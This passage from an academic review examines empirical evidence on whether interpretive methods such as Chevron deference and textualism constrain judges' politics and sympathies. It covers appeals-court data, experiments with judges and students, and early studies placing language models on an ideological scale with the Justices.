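Their figures for the Justices also bear on Scalia's argument that a textualist will often find a statute clear and so will defer less often. Scalia, Chevron's most vocal supporter, was the least deferential Justice, and Breyer, its most vocal critic, was the most deferential. If clear text explained this, the conservative Justices should have rejected liberal and conservative agency readings at about the same rate. Under Chevron, they upheld 76% of the conservative decisions and 46% of the liberal ones. Liberal agency decisions may have stretched the text more often, but in the same cases the liberal Justices upheld the liberal decisions more often than the conservative ones.

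### Appeals panels with and without Chevron

Barnett and colleagues had the baseline that Miles and Sunstein lacked. They used every published appeals decision from 2003 to 2013 that discussed Chevron or the weaker Skidmore deference. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), a court gives an agency's view as much weight as its reasoning and consistency deserve. The decisions covered 1,613 agency interpretations from all the circuits, 29% of them in immigration cases and 14% in environmental cases. The panels applied Chevron to about 72.5% of the interpretations and upheld 77% of those, compared with fewer than 55% of the rest.

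They coded 464 agency readings as liberal and 985 as conservative, according to whose interests each one favored. They counted readings that favored taxpayers as liberal, the reverse of the Supreme Court Database's rule, though tax is not among the largest subjects in the data. They scored each judge by the politics of the appointing president and home-state senators, and averaged the scores of the judges in the majority. They then estimated how often the most liberal and most conservative panels in the data would agree with the agency, holding other features of the case constant.

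| Agency's reading | Doctrine | Most liberal panels agree | Most conservative panels agree | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Chevron | 91% | 66% | 25 |
| Liberal | Weaker deference or none | 81% | 18% | 63 |
| Conservative | Chevron | 51% | 74% | 23 |
| Conservative | Weaker deference or none | 24% | 60% | 36 |

When panels applied Chevron, the gap between liberal and conservative panels in how often they accepted an agency's reading was 38 percentage points narrower for liberal readings and 13 points narrower for conservative ones. The difference came mainly from panels ideologically opposed to the agency's reading. The most conservative panels accepted 66% of liberal readings under Chevron and 18% without it. Barnett and colleagues conclude that Chevron constrained partisanship powerfully but not completely, because a gap of about 25 points remained.

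The evidence that Chevron raised agencies' success is strong, but the evidence that it narrowed the gap is weaker than the table suggests. Some narrowing follows automatically when a rule makes every panel defer more, because panels that already agree 81% of the time have little room to rise. The published coefficients imply that if Chevron had raised agreement generally without weakening the influence of judges' politics, the gap for liberal readings would still have fallen from 63 points to about 45. That is still a constraint, since politics would decide fewer cases. But the further fall to 25 depends on an estimate with a coefficient of 1.29 and a standard error of 1.14, which chance could easily produce. For conservative readings, the general increase alone would leave the gap at about 34 points, so nearly all the narrowing depends on a similarly uncertain estimate (−0.51, with a standard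 error of 0.73).

Barnett and colleagues correctly warn that a single coefficient in a logistic regression is not enough to judge this kind of effect. They therefore plotted the difference Chevron made for panels at each point on the political scale and found it significant for nearly all of them. The results show that most panels upheld agencies more often under Chevron, but they don't test whether the gap between the panels shrank.

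The ideology score is also flawed because it leaves out dissenters, so a case's result can affect the score. A panel with a liberal, a moderate and a conservative judge counts as fairly liberal if the conservative dissents, but fairly conservative if the liberal does. This exaggerates the link between politics and results, though only in divided cases, which are a small minority in the appeals courts.

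### Choosing when to defer

The more serious problem is that panels could sometimes choose whether to apply Chevron. *Mead* limited that choice in 2001. Chevron then generally applied if Congress had let the agency make rules or decide cases with the force of law and the agency had used that power, but judges could still disagree about whether a particular agency interpretation qualified.

In an earlier paper, *The Politics of Invoking Chevron Deference*, the same three researchers examined how panels chose whether to apply Chevron. When the agency's interpretation was liberal, a panel's politics made no measurable difference to that choice. When the interpretation was conservative, the most liberal panels were up to 16 percentage points less likely to apply Chevron than the most conservative ones.

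Selective use of this kind can look like constraint. Suppose liberal panels review 100 conservative readings and would uphold 50 of them under any doctrine. They apply Chevron in 40 of the 50 cases where they uphold the agency and in 25 of the 50 where they reject its reading. They then agree with the agency in 40 of 65 Chevron cases (62%) and in 10 of the other 35 (29%). Chevron seems to have doubled their agreement rate, though it changed no vote. Selective use could explain much of the 13-point narrowing for conservative readings. The larger narrowing for liberal readings is less open to this objection but has other problems. The agency readings that fell outside Chevron were often informal, had gone through less procedure, and may have been weaker.

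Chevron also appears to have affected some appeals courts much more than others. Barnett and Walker's earlier *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* found that the Sixth Circuit upheld agencies 88% of the time when it applied Chevron and 39% when it did not. In the Eighth Circuit, the figures were 76% and 71%.

### Politics at step one

Appeals courts upheld the agency in almost 94% of the cases that reached step two, where the panel had already found the statute ambiguous, compared with just under 39% of those they resolved at step one. The important decision was therefore whether the statute was clear.

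Barnett and colleagues found signs that politics affected whether panels considered a statute clear. When the agency's reading was liberal, the most conservative panels had a 40% chance of finding the statute clear, compared with 19% for the most liberal panels. When the reading was conservative, the most liberal panels had a 41% chance and the most conservative 27%. Both effects are significant only at the 10% level, but they are in the direction one would expect if judges found clear text more readily when it let them reject a reading they disliked.

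If conservative judges tend to be textualists, and textualists find more statutes clear, conservative panels should stop at step one more often overall. Barnett and colleagues found that they did not. But judges' politics is only a rough stand-in for their method, and individual textualists could differ from the average. Judge Raymond Kethledge of the Sixth Circuit, a Republican appointee, wrote after nearly ten years on the bench that he had never had occasion to find a statute ambiguous.

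At step two, politics had little effect, at least among conservatives. The most conservative tenth of panels upheld 97% of liberal readings and 96% of conservative ones, while the most liberal tenth upheld 90% and 78%. The rule appears to have constrained judges, but a panel determined to reject a reading could have done so at step one, and these figures would not include its decision.

Individual judges varied a great deal. Stephen Reinhardt, a liberal on the Ninth Circuit, voted for every liberal agency reading he reviewed and 22% of the conservative ones. Jane Roth, a conservative on the Third Circuit, accepted 89% of conservative readings and 33% of liberal ones. Yet ten of the 30 conservative judges who appeared most often accepted liberal readings more often than conservative ones, by 15 to 37 percentage points. Liberal judges very rarely showed the reverse pattern. Each judge reviewed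 few readings, in some cases only about 20, and voted with two colleagues, so these figures are better evidence that judges varied than of any one judge's tendencies.

### Colleagues from the other party

Cross and Tiller proposed that a judge from the other party changes how colleagues vote by acting as a whistleblower, who can threaten to expose a majority that ignores the law. In their data, when deference would lead to a result that the panel's majority disliked, one-party panels deferred 33% of the time and mixed panels 62%, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Sunstein and his colleagues have suggested another mechanism, in which like-minded people who deliberate together move toward more extreme positions. Either could produce the pattern that Miles and Sunstein found.

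Barnett and colleagues looked for the same effect in their larger dataset, where about 26% of panels had judges from only one party, and found none. One-party panels were, if anything, slightly more willing to accept readings that went against their politics. They suggest that appeals courts may have accepted Chevron more fully by 2003, or that the earlier result was specific to one court over five years. They also suggest that Chevron restrained judges so well that having a colleague from the other party made little further difference.

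Another possible reason is that the two teams measured different things. Miles and Sunstein asked how a Republican appointee's vote changed when she sat with Democratic appointees. Barnett and colleagues asked whether having a mixed panel mattered after they controlled for the panel's average politics. A panel of two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee is usually more moderate on average than a panel of three Republican appointees. If the Democratic appointee pulls her colleagues toward the middle, controlling for the average will remove some of her influence from the result. Barnett and colleagues' finding is therefore good evidence against whistleblowing as a separate force, but weaker evidence that colleagues have no influence.

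### Interpretive philosophy on the Seventh Circuit

Studies of Chevron provide little evidence on whether textualists and purposivists on the appeals courts decide cases differently. Czarnezki and Ford (2006), in *The Phantom Philosophy?*, tested this on the Seventh Circuit. They measured each judge's interpretive philosophy mainly by coding opinions for the tools the judges used, then examined what predicted whether two judges on the same panel would agree. They reasoned that if method drives decisions, judges with similar methods should agree more often.

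Czarnezki and Ford found that the judges' experience on the bench together was a significant predictor, but similar philosophy and similar ideology were not. They infer that judging has more to do with solving problems and keeping good relations with colleagues than with the theories that divide academics.

If they are right, both sides of the constraint debate may be focusing on the wrong factors, at least in these courts' ordinary work. But their test could easily miss a real effect. The vast majority of appeals decisions are unanimous, so there is little disagreement for any factor to explain, and judges on one court may not differ enough in method to show its influence. Agreement is also an indirect measure, since a textualist and a purposivist may agree in an easy case even if method matters in a hard one.

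In *Protean Statutory Interpretation in the Courts of Appeals* (2017), Brudney and Baum describe appeals judges as more pragmatic and eclectic than the Justices in their use of dictionaries and legislative history. According to Nash, Brudney and Baum think the Justices have stronger incentives to adopt a distinctive method because they have more time and higher status. This fits Czarnezki and Ford's finding. It also limits what can be learned about textualism from the appeals courts, because judges who use whichever tool seems useful in each case are not a fair test of the constraint hypothesis.

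### After Loper Bright

The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. They can still defer where Congress has given an agency discretion, but a general power to make rules is not enough, according to a speaker quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*. In the face-mask case, the panel would now choose the best reading of "protective clothing" unless Congress had, for example, told the Department to define the term. Chevron's end is consistent with Nash's account of which methods last, since its critics had constitutional arguments against it.

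Barnett and colleagues warned in 2018 that ending Chevron could give partisanship a larger role. If panels now decided all cases as they did the non-Chevron ones, the gap between the most liberal and most conservative panels would be 63 points for liberal agency readings and 36 for conservative ones. This is a rough forecast at best, because the non-Chevron cases were a selected minority.

Early counts cover agencies' overall success. *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supports regulation, examined 91 federal decisions from roughly the first 14 months after the ruling. Agencies won 57% of them, and the group found that courts applied the ruling too inconsistently to form a real framework. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), a reply from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a group on the other side, accepts the fall from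 roughly 70% and welcomes it as proof that judges are again saying what the law is. With 91 decisions, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. The new rate is close to the just under 55% that Barnett and colleagues found when appeals courts did not apply Chevron.

Government lawyers describe a smaller change. Thomson Reuters reports that an official from the Justice Department's tax litigation branch called agencies' win rates "pretty consistent" so far. Lucero (2026) reports in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* that a department lawyer said appeals courts have mostly upheld agencies' readings. Both accounts can be true, since agencies with a 57% win rate win most cases. Stiglitz (2026) suggests in *Deference Realities* that researchers predicting Loper Bright's effects should pay more attention to courts'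 capacity, including their numbers of judges and clerks, than to the doctrine's wording.

A lower win rate doesn't show that the partisan gap has widened. The rate could fall by the same amount whether liberal and conservative panels both became somewhat stricter with agencies or only the panels that disliked an agency's reading of the law did. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* separates judges by party and found that the labor board won 62% of its cases before panels of three Republican appointees, nearly 30% lower than its rate before three Democratic appointees. But Miles and Sunstein found a 35-point gap between one-party panels on liberal agency decisions when Chevron was in full force, so a gap of this size isn't by itself a sign that ending Chevron made judges more partisan.

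A proper test would compare panels in the same circuits before and after June 2024, grouping them by the judges' politics and by whether the agency's reading was liberal or conservative. The results would still be hard to interpret, because the presidency changed hands seven months after the ruling and the new administration's agencies issued different readings for the courts to review.

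## Experiments with judges, lawyers and students who read the same text

An experimenter can give many people the same statute and the same dispute and change one detail at random, which avoids comparing different cases. Suppose a group of judges reads about a meat-plant worker who wants pay for taking off her apron. Half read that she is a union organizer, and the other half read that she campaigns against unions. The statute doesn't mention unions. If liberal judges rule for the organizer more often than for the campaigner, and conservative judges do the opposite, either chance or their politics explains the difference.

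Few judges have time to take part in experiments, so researchers often study law students instead. Experiments so far have had conflicting results on whether judges are better than students at keeping irrelevant considerations out of their decisions. One researcher told participants which interpretive method to use and found that those who followed the plain text were less influenced by sympathy for a party. There is less evidence that focusing on the text keeps people's opinions about policy out of their decisions.

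### Law students who tried to set their preferences aside

Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani ran two sets of surveys. *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* (2010) distinguishes two things a judge may mean by calling a statute ambiguous. She may mean that she is unsure how to read it, or that ordinary readers of English would disagree about it. The researchers asked law students both questions. Students with strong views about who should win were much less likely to call the statute ambiguous when they gave their own opinion. Their answers had much less to do with their preferences when they were asked whether an ordinary reader would find it ambiguous.

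The second set of surveys asked what the statutes meant. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011), in *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, surveyed more than 1,500 law students, most of them in their first semester, and reported in detail on four disputes taken from Supreme Court cases:

- whether a drug dealer who offers to trade a gun for cocaine "uses" a firearm, which lengthens his sentence
- whether a man who sold a pornographic tape had to know that a performer was a minor
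- whether a man who lied on a security questionnaire had to know that it would go to the government
- whether "a reasonable attorney's fee" includes the fees of experts, much the same question that later divided Alito and Breyer in *Murphy*

Each student said who should win as a matter of policy, on a four-point scale from strong support for one side to strong support for the other. Students were then told to set that preference aside and say which side's reading of the statute was better. Some judged for themselves which reading fit the ordinary meaning, some judged which fit the drafters' intent, and others predicted which one ordinary readers of English would choose.

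The table, calculated from the published regressions, shows how far students' answers moved toward one side's reading, on a four-point scale, for each one-step increase in their preference for that side to win. Zero would mean that preferences made no difference.

| Case | Own view of ordinary meaning | Drafters' intent | What ordinary readers would think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading a gun | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
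| Pornographic tape | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Security questionnaire | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Attorney's fee | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| All cases | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

In the tape case, 85% of students who strongly wanted the government to win thought it had the better reading, compared with 11% of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. When the question was about ordinary readers, the figures were 37% and 40%.

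The comparison between ordinary meaning and drafters' intent favors neither side in the dispute between textualists and purposivists. Students' own sense of the words followed their preferences about as closely as their guesses about what Congress wanted. Asking about intent changed some answers, but mostly toward the government. In the tape case, 89% of the students who strongly favored the defendant thought the ordinary meaning supported him, and only 67% thought the drafters' intent did. The share hardly changed among students who favored the government. Farnsworth and colleagues suggest that people imagine legislators are more eager than they are themselves to put offenders in jail.

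They offer two explanations for why the question about ordinary readers worked better. The question may direct attention to the conventional meaning of the words, which doesn't depend on the student. Students may also project their good sense onto legislators but think of ordinary readers as slightly duller than themselves. Some textualists already favor this question. Easterbrook appeals to a reasonable user of words other than the judge, and Scalia often argued from what an ordinary person would take a statute to mean.

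Asking how ordinary readers would understand a text has limits as a remedy, however. In the tape case, between 57% and 63% of every group thought that ordinary readers would side with the defendant. Preferences had almost no influence, but the students were close to evenly divided, so a judge who relied on this question would still have had a hard case. In the gun case, the students generally agreed that ordinary readers would side with the defendant, but the Supreme Court had ruled 6–3 for the government. It is also hard to check whether the students were right, because real readers have preferences too. Farnsworth and colleagues conclude that the ordinary reader is best understood as a thought experiment.

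They also asked students to predict what a court would do, and report that this didn't help because the predictions also followed the students' preferences. Their figures are more mixed. In the attorney's fee case, predictions moved by about 0.16 for each step in preference, compared with 0.26 when students imagined an ordinary reader. In the gun case, predictions moved by 0.18, compared with 0.07. Predicting a court's decision may therefore work about as well as imagining an ordinary reader in some cases.

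The surveys varied the interpretive question but only measured students' preferences, so students could have come to prefer the side whose reading seemed better, instead of choosing the reading that suited their preferences. However, students reported the same preferences whichever interpretive question they received, which is evidence against this. Each student also gave a preference and a reading for the same case, and may have wanted the two to look consistent. Changing the order of the questions made no difference, but it wouldn't remove the wish to be consistent. *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2013), the follow-up journal article, repeats both main findings.

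Farnsworth and colleagues doubt that judges are any better. In earlier surveys, students at the end of their first year gave the same pattern of answers as students at the start. In the Supreme Court's divided criminal cases since 1953, Justices who often sided with the government on constitutional questions also tended to do so on statutes and rules, with a correlation of .94. No theory of interpretation obviously explains why votes on such different texts would be so similar. But the voting comparison covers only the hardest criminal cases on one court, and a year of law school is a small part of a judge's training.

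### Kavanaugh on ambiguity

Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, used Farnsworth's work in a 2017 lecture. In *The Role of the Judiciary in Maintaining the Separation of Powers*, Kavanaugh (2018) argued that judges have no neutral way to decide whether a statute is ambiguous. That decision mattered because, at the time, a finding of ambiguity allowed a judge to consult legislative history, avoid a reading that raised constitutional doubts, or defer to an agency under Chevron.

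Kavanaugh described two problems. Judges don't agree on how clear a statute must be to count as clear, and even if they did, they couldn't reliably measure how clear a particular statute is. Suppose two judges both think it 70% likely that "protective clothing" includes face masks. He said he applied something like a 60/40 or 65/35 rule, so he would call the statute clear and rule for the worker. He thought some of his colleagues applied something closer to 90/10, at least in certain cases. Those colleagues would call the statute ambiguous and turn to a committee report, which might favor the employer. No precedent establishes which threshold is correct.

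Kavanaugh added that preferences can unconsciously affect whether a judge finds a statute ambiguous. The parties brief every issue at once, so the judge already knows what result each answer would lead to. The students' answers in the ambiguity surveys and the signs of political influence at Chevron's first step both fit his account.

Kavanaugh proposed that judges stop asking whether a statute is ambiguous and choose the best reading, which he thought they could do neutrally in most cases. The 2011 surveys give some reason to doubt this. The students in them only had to choose the better reading, without deciding whether anything was ambiguous, and their choices still followed their preferences. Dropping the threshold question removes one point at which a judge's politics can enter, but the judge still has to compare the two readings. Kavanaugh's answer was that judges, unlike first-semester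 students, have the training to make that comparison.

### Judges who divided over climate change but not over statutes

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested whether training makes that difference. They gave 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public the same two statutory problems, which they had designed to trigger unconscious political bias in members of the public. They measured participants' cultural values instead of party, using one scale from support for social hierarchy to support for equality and another from putting the individual first to putting the community first.

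In one problem, participants had to decide whether people had littered by leaving water dispensers outdoors for others to drink from. In the other, they had to decide whether a public officer had violated a disclosure statute by alerting a family-counseling center. The center was pro-choice in one version and anti-abortion in the other, but the statute was the same.

The public divided along cultural lines on both problems, though less sharply on the disclosure problem. Kahan and colleagues found that when the center was pro-choice, 52% of egalitarian individualists, presumably the group most sympathetic to abortion rights, thought the officer had broken the law, as did 53% of their cultural opposites, the hierarchical communitarians. When the center was anti-abortion, the share of egalitarian individualists who thought so rose to 60%, and the two groups diverged.

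Law students divided in the same way, only modestly less than the public, but judges and lawyers did not. Judges with different values reached the same answers on the problems that split the public, although they were as divided as the public about climate change and the legalization of marijuana.

This result is surprising because other research on political reasoning has found that people who are good at slow, analytical thinking tend to be more divided on politically charged questions. They are better at finding reasons to believe what their group believes. In an earlier study, state judges averaged 1.23 on a standard test of such thinking, against about 0.65 for the general population. If analytical skill were all that mattered, judges should have divided more than anyone.

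Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to professional judgment. Strong chess players see at a glance which positions are promising because they have seen thousands of them, not necessarily because they calculate further ahead than weaker players. Kahan and colleagues think experienced lawyers likewise see which facts of a dispute matter. They borrow the term "situation sense" from Llewellyn, whose list of opposing canons had suggested that formal rules leave judges a free choice. Llewellyn also thought that lawyers usually agree about outcomes because of their shared training. On this account, a trained reader notices the container and the definition of litter, and pays little attention to the politics of the people who left it.

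An earlier experiment by Richard Redding and N. Dickon Reppucci suggests the same thing. They showed judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters murder. The students' opinions about the death penalty affected whether they would admit the research as evidence, but the judges' opinions did not. However, both groups' opinions affected how much weight they gave the research in deciding whether the death penalty is constitutional. Kahan and colleagues argue that this second result isn't good evidence of bias, since the constitutional question may properly depend on moral values.

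The experiment by Kahan and colleagues is good evidence that a judge's values don't automatically affect how she reads a statute, but weaker evidence that any theory of interpretation constrains her. The judges agreed without being told to be textualists or purposivists, so training or experience could have produced the agreement, whatever method they preferred. This fits Czarnezki and Ford's finding that similar interpretive philosophies did little to explain when Seventh Circuit judges agreed.

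### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

Other experiments tested whether judges favor parties they sympathize with. Katz's *Reducing Sympathy Bias* reports that Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie asked judges whether pasting a fake visa into a genuine passport counts as forging an identification document. Some judges read that the defendant had entered the country to track down someone who had stolen from a drug cartel, and others that he had come to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant. His reasons have no bearing on what counts as forgery, but they influenced the judges.

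Kahan and colleagues object that some of these experiments didn't isolate the effect of sympathy. In one about medical marijuana, the statute required a serious or debilitating condition. The sympathetic defendant was dying of bone cancer, while the unsympathetic one had occasional mild seizures that were "not debilitating". Judges who favored the cancer patient may just have been following the statute.

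Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges a more realistic task. The judges had 55 minutes to decide a real war-crimes appeal from an international tribunal, using briefs that the researchers had written around one easily understood question of law. In a two-by-two design, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic in legally irrelevant ways, and a weak precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it. The researchers later reported that 31 judges took part, so each of the four versions had about eight.

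The precedent had no detectable effect. The rate at which judges affirmed the lower court's decision differed between the two defendants by 45 percent (presumably percentage points). Law professors surveyed by the researchers had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal arguments and policy, but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. If Cross or Brudney and Baum had coded these opinions, they would have recorded judges relying on legal sources and found nothing to show what distinguished the judges who affirmed from those who reversed. This is the clearest experimental support for the suspicion that opinions are a poor guide to what moved a judge's vote. The judges weren't necessarily hiding anything, since they may not have known that the defendant had influenced them.

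In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same case to 91 students from elite US law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and were not swayed by the defendant.

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary dispute and 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a car accident. Some courts settle such questions with a rule, for example that the law of the place of the accident always applies. Others use a standard, for example that the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute applies, which leaves the judge more to weigh. Klerman and Spamann varied the case in three ways to test whether the law affected the judges' decisions, whether it did so more under a rule than under a standard, and whether sympathy for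 a party mattered.

They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that rules constrained judges more than standards, and no evidence that sympathy affected them. So the judges had not simply replaced law with sympathy. Some of the variation may have been error. Eric Posner, who has since rerun both this case and the war-crimes appeal on language models, said in a lecture that the judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made factual or legal mistakes (reported in University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, 2026).

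### Why the experiments with judges seem to disagree

Kahan and colleagues found that judges were less biased than law students, while Spamann and Klöhn found that judges were more biased. Both findings can be right because the studies tested different things.

Kahan and colleagues looked for disagreement between judges with different values, while Spamann and Klöhn looked for a fact that moved judges in general. Suppose every judge on a court, liberal or conservative, is 20 percentage points more likely to rule for a remorseful defendant than for a defiant one. The court has a strong sympathy bias, but its liberal and conservative judges do not differ in it. Spamann and Klöhn's result therefore does not show that judges' politics affected their votes, nor does Kahan and colleagues' result show that judges ignore a party's character.

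The tasks also differed. Kahan and colleagues asked short questions about whether a statute covered some conduct, which depended on matching facts to words. In the war-crimes appeal, the judges had to decide how much weight a weak precedent deserved, and a judge may reasonably give it little. Law students may be more inclined to follow any precedent in front of them because their exams reward finding the relevant authority. If so, the students' results show that they were more legalistic than the judges, but not necessarily that they would make better decisions.

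Low stakes could have distorted both experiments. A judge who cares about immigration or abortion gains nothing from twisting a statute in a survey, so Kahan and colleagues' results may not show how judges behave when the outcome matters to them. But law students and members of the public had nothing to gain either, and they still divided. Low stakes would explain the difference only if judges were more anxious than the others to look neutral, which is plausible because neutrality is part of their job.

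In the war-crimes appeal, low stakes probably made the law matter less than it would in court. The judges had no colleagues to persuade, no higher court could reverse them, and a mistake would harm nobody, so a tired judge might go with her first impression of the defendant. But a real defendant might arouse more sympathy than an invented one, so the experiment could also understate the bias.

Small samples are a more serious problem for Spamann and Klöhn. Only about 15 or 16 judges decided each defendant's case, so one vote changes a rate by more than six points. The 45-point difference has a margin of error of about 30 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 15 to 75 points. A study this small can also detect only large effects, so the effects it does detect are likely to be overestimates. The result for precedent is even less certain, because the study could not have distinguished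 a 30-point increase in the affirmance rate from chance.

With 61 judges, Klerman and Spamann could detect somewhat smaller effects, but they could still have missed a sympathy effect of 20 points. Their comparison of rules with standards depends on four groups of about 15 judges each and has a margin of error as large as 50 points, so it provides very little evidence about whether rules constrain judges more than standards do.

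Kahan and colleagues tested 253 judges, eight times as many as Spamann and Klöhn, but they needed the larger sample because they were looking for differences between cultural groups. If the judges had split evenly among four groups and two versions of a problem, each combination would have had about 32 judges, and the difference between any two would have had a margin of error of at least 20 percentage points. A regression that uses all the judges together is more precise, but egalitarian individualists among the public shifted by only eight points on the disclosure problem, and a shift that small among judges would have been easy to miss. The evidence that judges resist cultural bias is stronger for the littering problem, where the public divided more.

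### Telling people which method to use

None of these experiments with judges assigned an interpretive method, so participants might have chosen one selectively, as judges may in real opinions. In *Behind the Mask of Method*, Furgeson, Babcock and Shane tested whether people's preferred method shifts with the result it yields. Katz avoided the problem of selective choice by assigning methods at random, so his experiments are the most direct test of whether a method constrains the person who follows it.

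Katz told participants to focus on the plain meaning of the text, on how the legislature would have intended the law to be interpreted, or on the most reasonable policy. They read four problems, each in a sympathetic or an unsympathetic version. In one, the law entitled passengers to $400 if the "commencement of flight" was at least eight hours late, regardless of fault or harm. A plane left the gate 7 hours and 55 minutes late and took off 8 hours and 2 minutes late. In the sympathetic version, the crew's negligence caused the delay, which seriously inconvenienced a passenger who rarely complained. In the unsympathetic version, bad weather caused the delay, which did little harm to a passenger who often tried to get compensation for anything he could. Katz also adapted the littering problem from Kahan and colleagues, replacing its political content with a version in which the water was for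 hikers and one in which it was for drug smugglers.

The first experiment used 262 American laypeople, after Katz excluded those who failed an attention check. The second used 329 Israeli legal practitioners, 18 of whom had served as judges. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often participants ruled for the sympathetic party than for the unsympathetic one.

| Instruction | Laypeople, all four problems | Practitioners, the two problems where sympathy mattered |
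|---|---|---|
| Plain meaning | −1.5 | 8.6 |
| Legislature's intent | 21.7 | 25.0 |
| Policy | 26.4 | 27.9 |

Among laypeople, sympathy affected the results under the intent and policy instructions but not under the plain meaning instruction. The practitioners were less biased overall. Sympathy had a significant effect only in the flight and littering problems, and selecting those two after seeing the results probably inflates the figures in the last column. But Katz's preplanned analysis, which used all four problems, also found that practitioners who focused on plain meaning were significantly less biased than the others.

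Katz asked the practitioners for written reasons, and they mentioned the party's sympathetic or unsympathetic features in only 36 of 1,316 answers. As in the war-crimes appeal, people seldom cited the facts that had influenced them.

These are the best results for textualism in any of the experiments, but they don't seem to come from the text narrowing the range of acceptable answers, as Scalia and Garner would expect. Participants in Katz's separate survey didn't rate the text as clearer than intent or policy, and people who followed the plain meaning mostly agreed with each other less. Katz thinks the instruction worked by directing people's attention to one source, so they ignored the facts about the party. A method can therefore reduce bias without making decisions more predictable.

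It is also debatable how much of the difference was bias. A participant choosing the most reasonable policy on littering might sensibly treat water for hikers differently from water for smugglers. Katz acknowledges that some people may have thought these facts were relevant, though the written reasons suggest that few practitioners did. A textualist would see this as an argument for the plain meaning rule, which excludes considerations that other methods let in, while a purposivist may conclude only that some participants were following Katz's instructions.

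The students in Farnsworth and colleagues' surveys got no such benefit from focusing on ordinary meaning, probably because different things influenced the two groups of readers. Katz varied facts about a party, which a reader can ignore by looking only at the words. The students had opinions about the law itself, and someone who thinks armed drug dealers deserve longer sentences can look only at the phrase "uses a firearm" and still find that it covers trading a gun. The constraint hypothesis concerns the influence of such opinions. Katz found no sign that participants' politics changed how much sympathy affected them, but he didn't test whether the plain meaning instruction brought liberals and conservatives closer together.

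He also gave participants no committee reports or other evidence of what the legislature wanted, so those who followed intent or policy had to guess. To test the purposivists' claim that legislative history constrains judges, a researcher would have to give some participants a committee report that favored the party they disliked and see whether they followed it.

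## Language models as judges: political lean and adherence to rules

Researchers have begun giving language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same tasks as judges. Some judges already consult them. One federal appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In surveys reported by the University of Chicago Law School, a majority of federal judges said they use AI tools in some way. When researchers had models vote in Supreme Court cases without naming an interpretive method, every model they plotted was to the left of Roberts and Kennedy, though this is weak evidence of a liberal way of reading law. In experiments where the law pointed fairly clearly to one answer, several models followed it more strictly than human judges did. These findings are compatible because a model's political lean matters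 most where the law leaves the answer open.

### Placing models on a scale with the Justices

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court Justices and voters in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. For the comparison with the Justices, they told each model to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge, gave it a description of a case, and generally allowed three answers: Side A, Side B or neither. They did not specify an interpretive method or ask for reasons. The latest version of the study covers 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026, including constitutional and statutory cases.

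They put the models and the Justices on one scale in four steps:

1. They built a grid with a row for each of 16 Justices and 40 models, and a column for each case.
2. They assumed that each Justice or model has one fixed position on a line. The chance of choosing a given side in a case is then Φ(βθ − α), where Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal curve. θ is the voter's position, α is how far along the line the case divides voters, and β is how sharply it divides them.
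3. A computer searched for the positions and case values that best explained the whole grid.
4. Reversing every position would explain the grid equally well, so they fixed Scalia on the positive side and Ginsburg on the negative side.

In a case with an α of 0.5 and a β of 1, a Justice at +2 takes the conservative side 93% of the time, one at 0 takes it 31% of the time, and one at −2 almost never does. If a model often takes the conservative side in such cases, its estimated position will move to the right. A unanimous case has a β near zero and provides almost no information about anyone's position. The method resembles the one behind the Martin-Quinn scores, except that each Justice keeps the same position for the whole period.

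Scalia, Thomas and Alito were at the conservative end, Roberts and Kennedy were slightly to their left, and the Democratic appointees were at the other end. All 32 models on the published chart were to the left of Roberts and Kennedy. GPT 5.4 Mini and GLM 5 Turbo were among the closest to the center, and a few small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, were further left than Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson.

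### Why the placement is weak evidence of a liberal lean

A model that answered by tossing a coin would also probably be placed to the left of Roberts and Kennedy. In cases that divided Scalia from Ginsburg, it would side with each about half the time, so the method would tend to place it near the middle. We would therefore expect a liberal model, a neutral one or one that didn't understand the cases to be placed to the left of these two moderate conservatives.

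Most models seem to have been close to even-handed in these cases on two other measures in the study. Aldahoul and colleagues found that most models agreed with the Democratic appointees and the Republican appointees at similar rates. They also coded each model's answer as +1 if it matched the usual Republican-appointed vote and −1 if it matched the usual Democratic-appointed vote, then calculated the variance, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a model that always takes the same side. The median model's variance was 0.99, which means a split no more lopsided than 55 to 45. The Justices' median variance, measured against their own group's usual vote, was 0.30, which means a Justice at that median voted with their group about 92% of the time.

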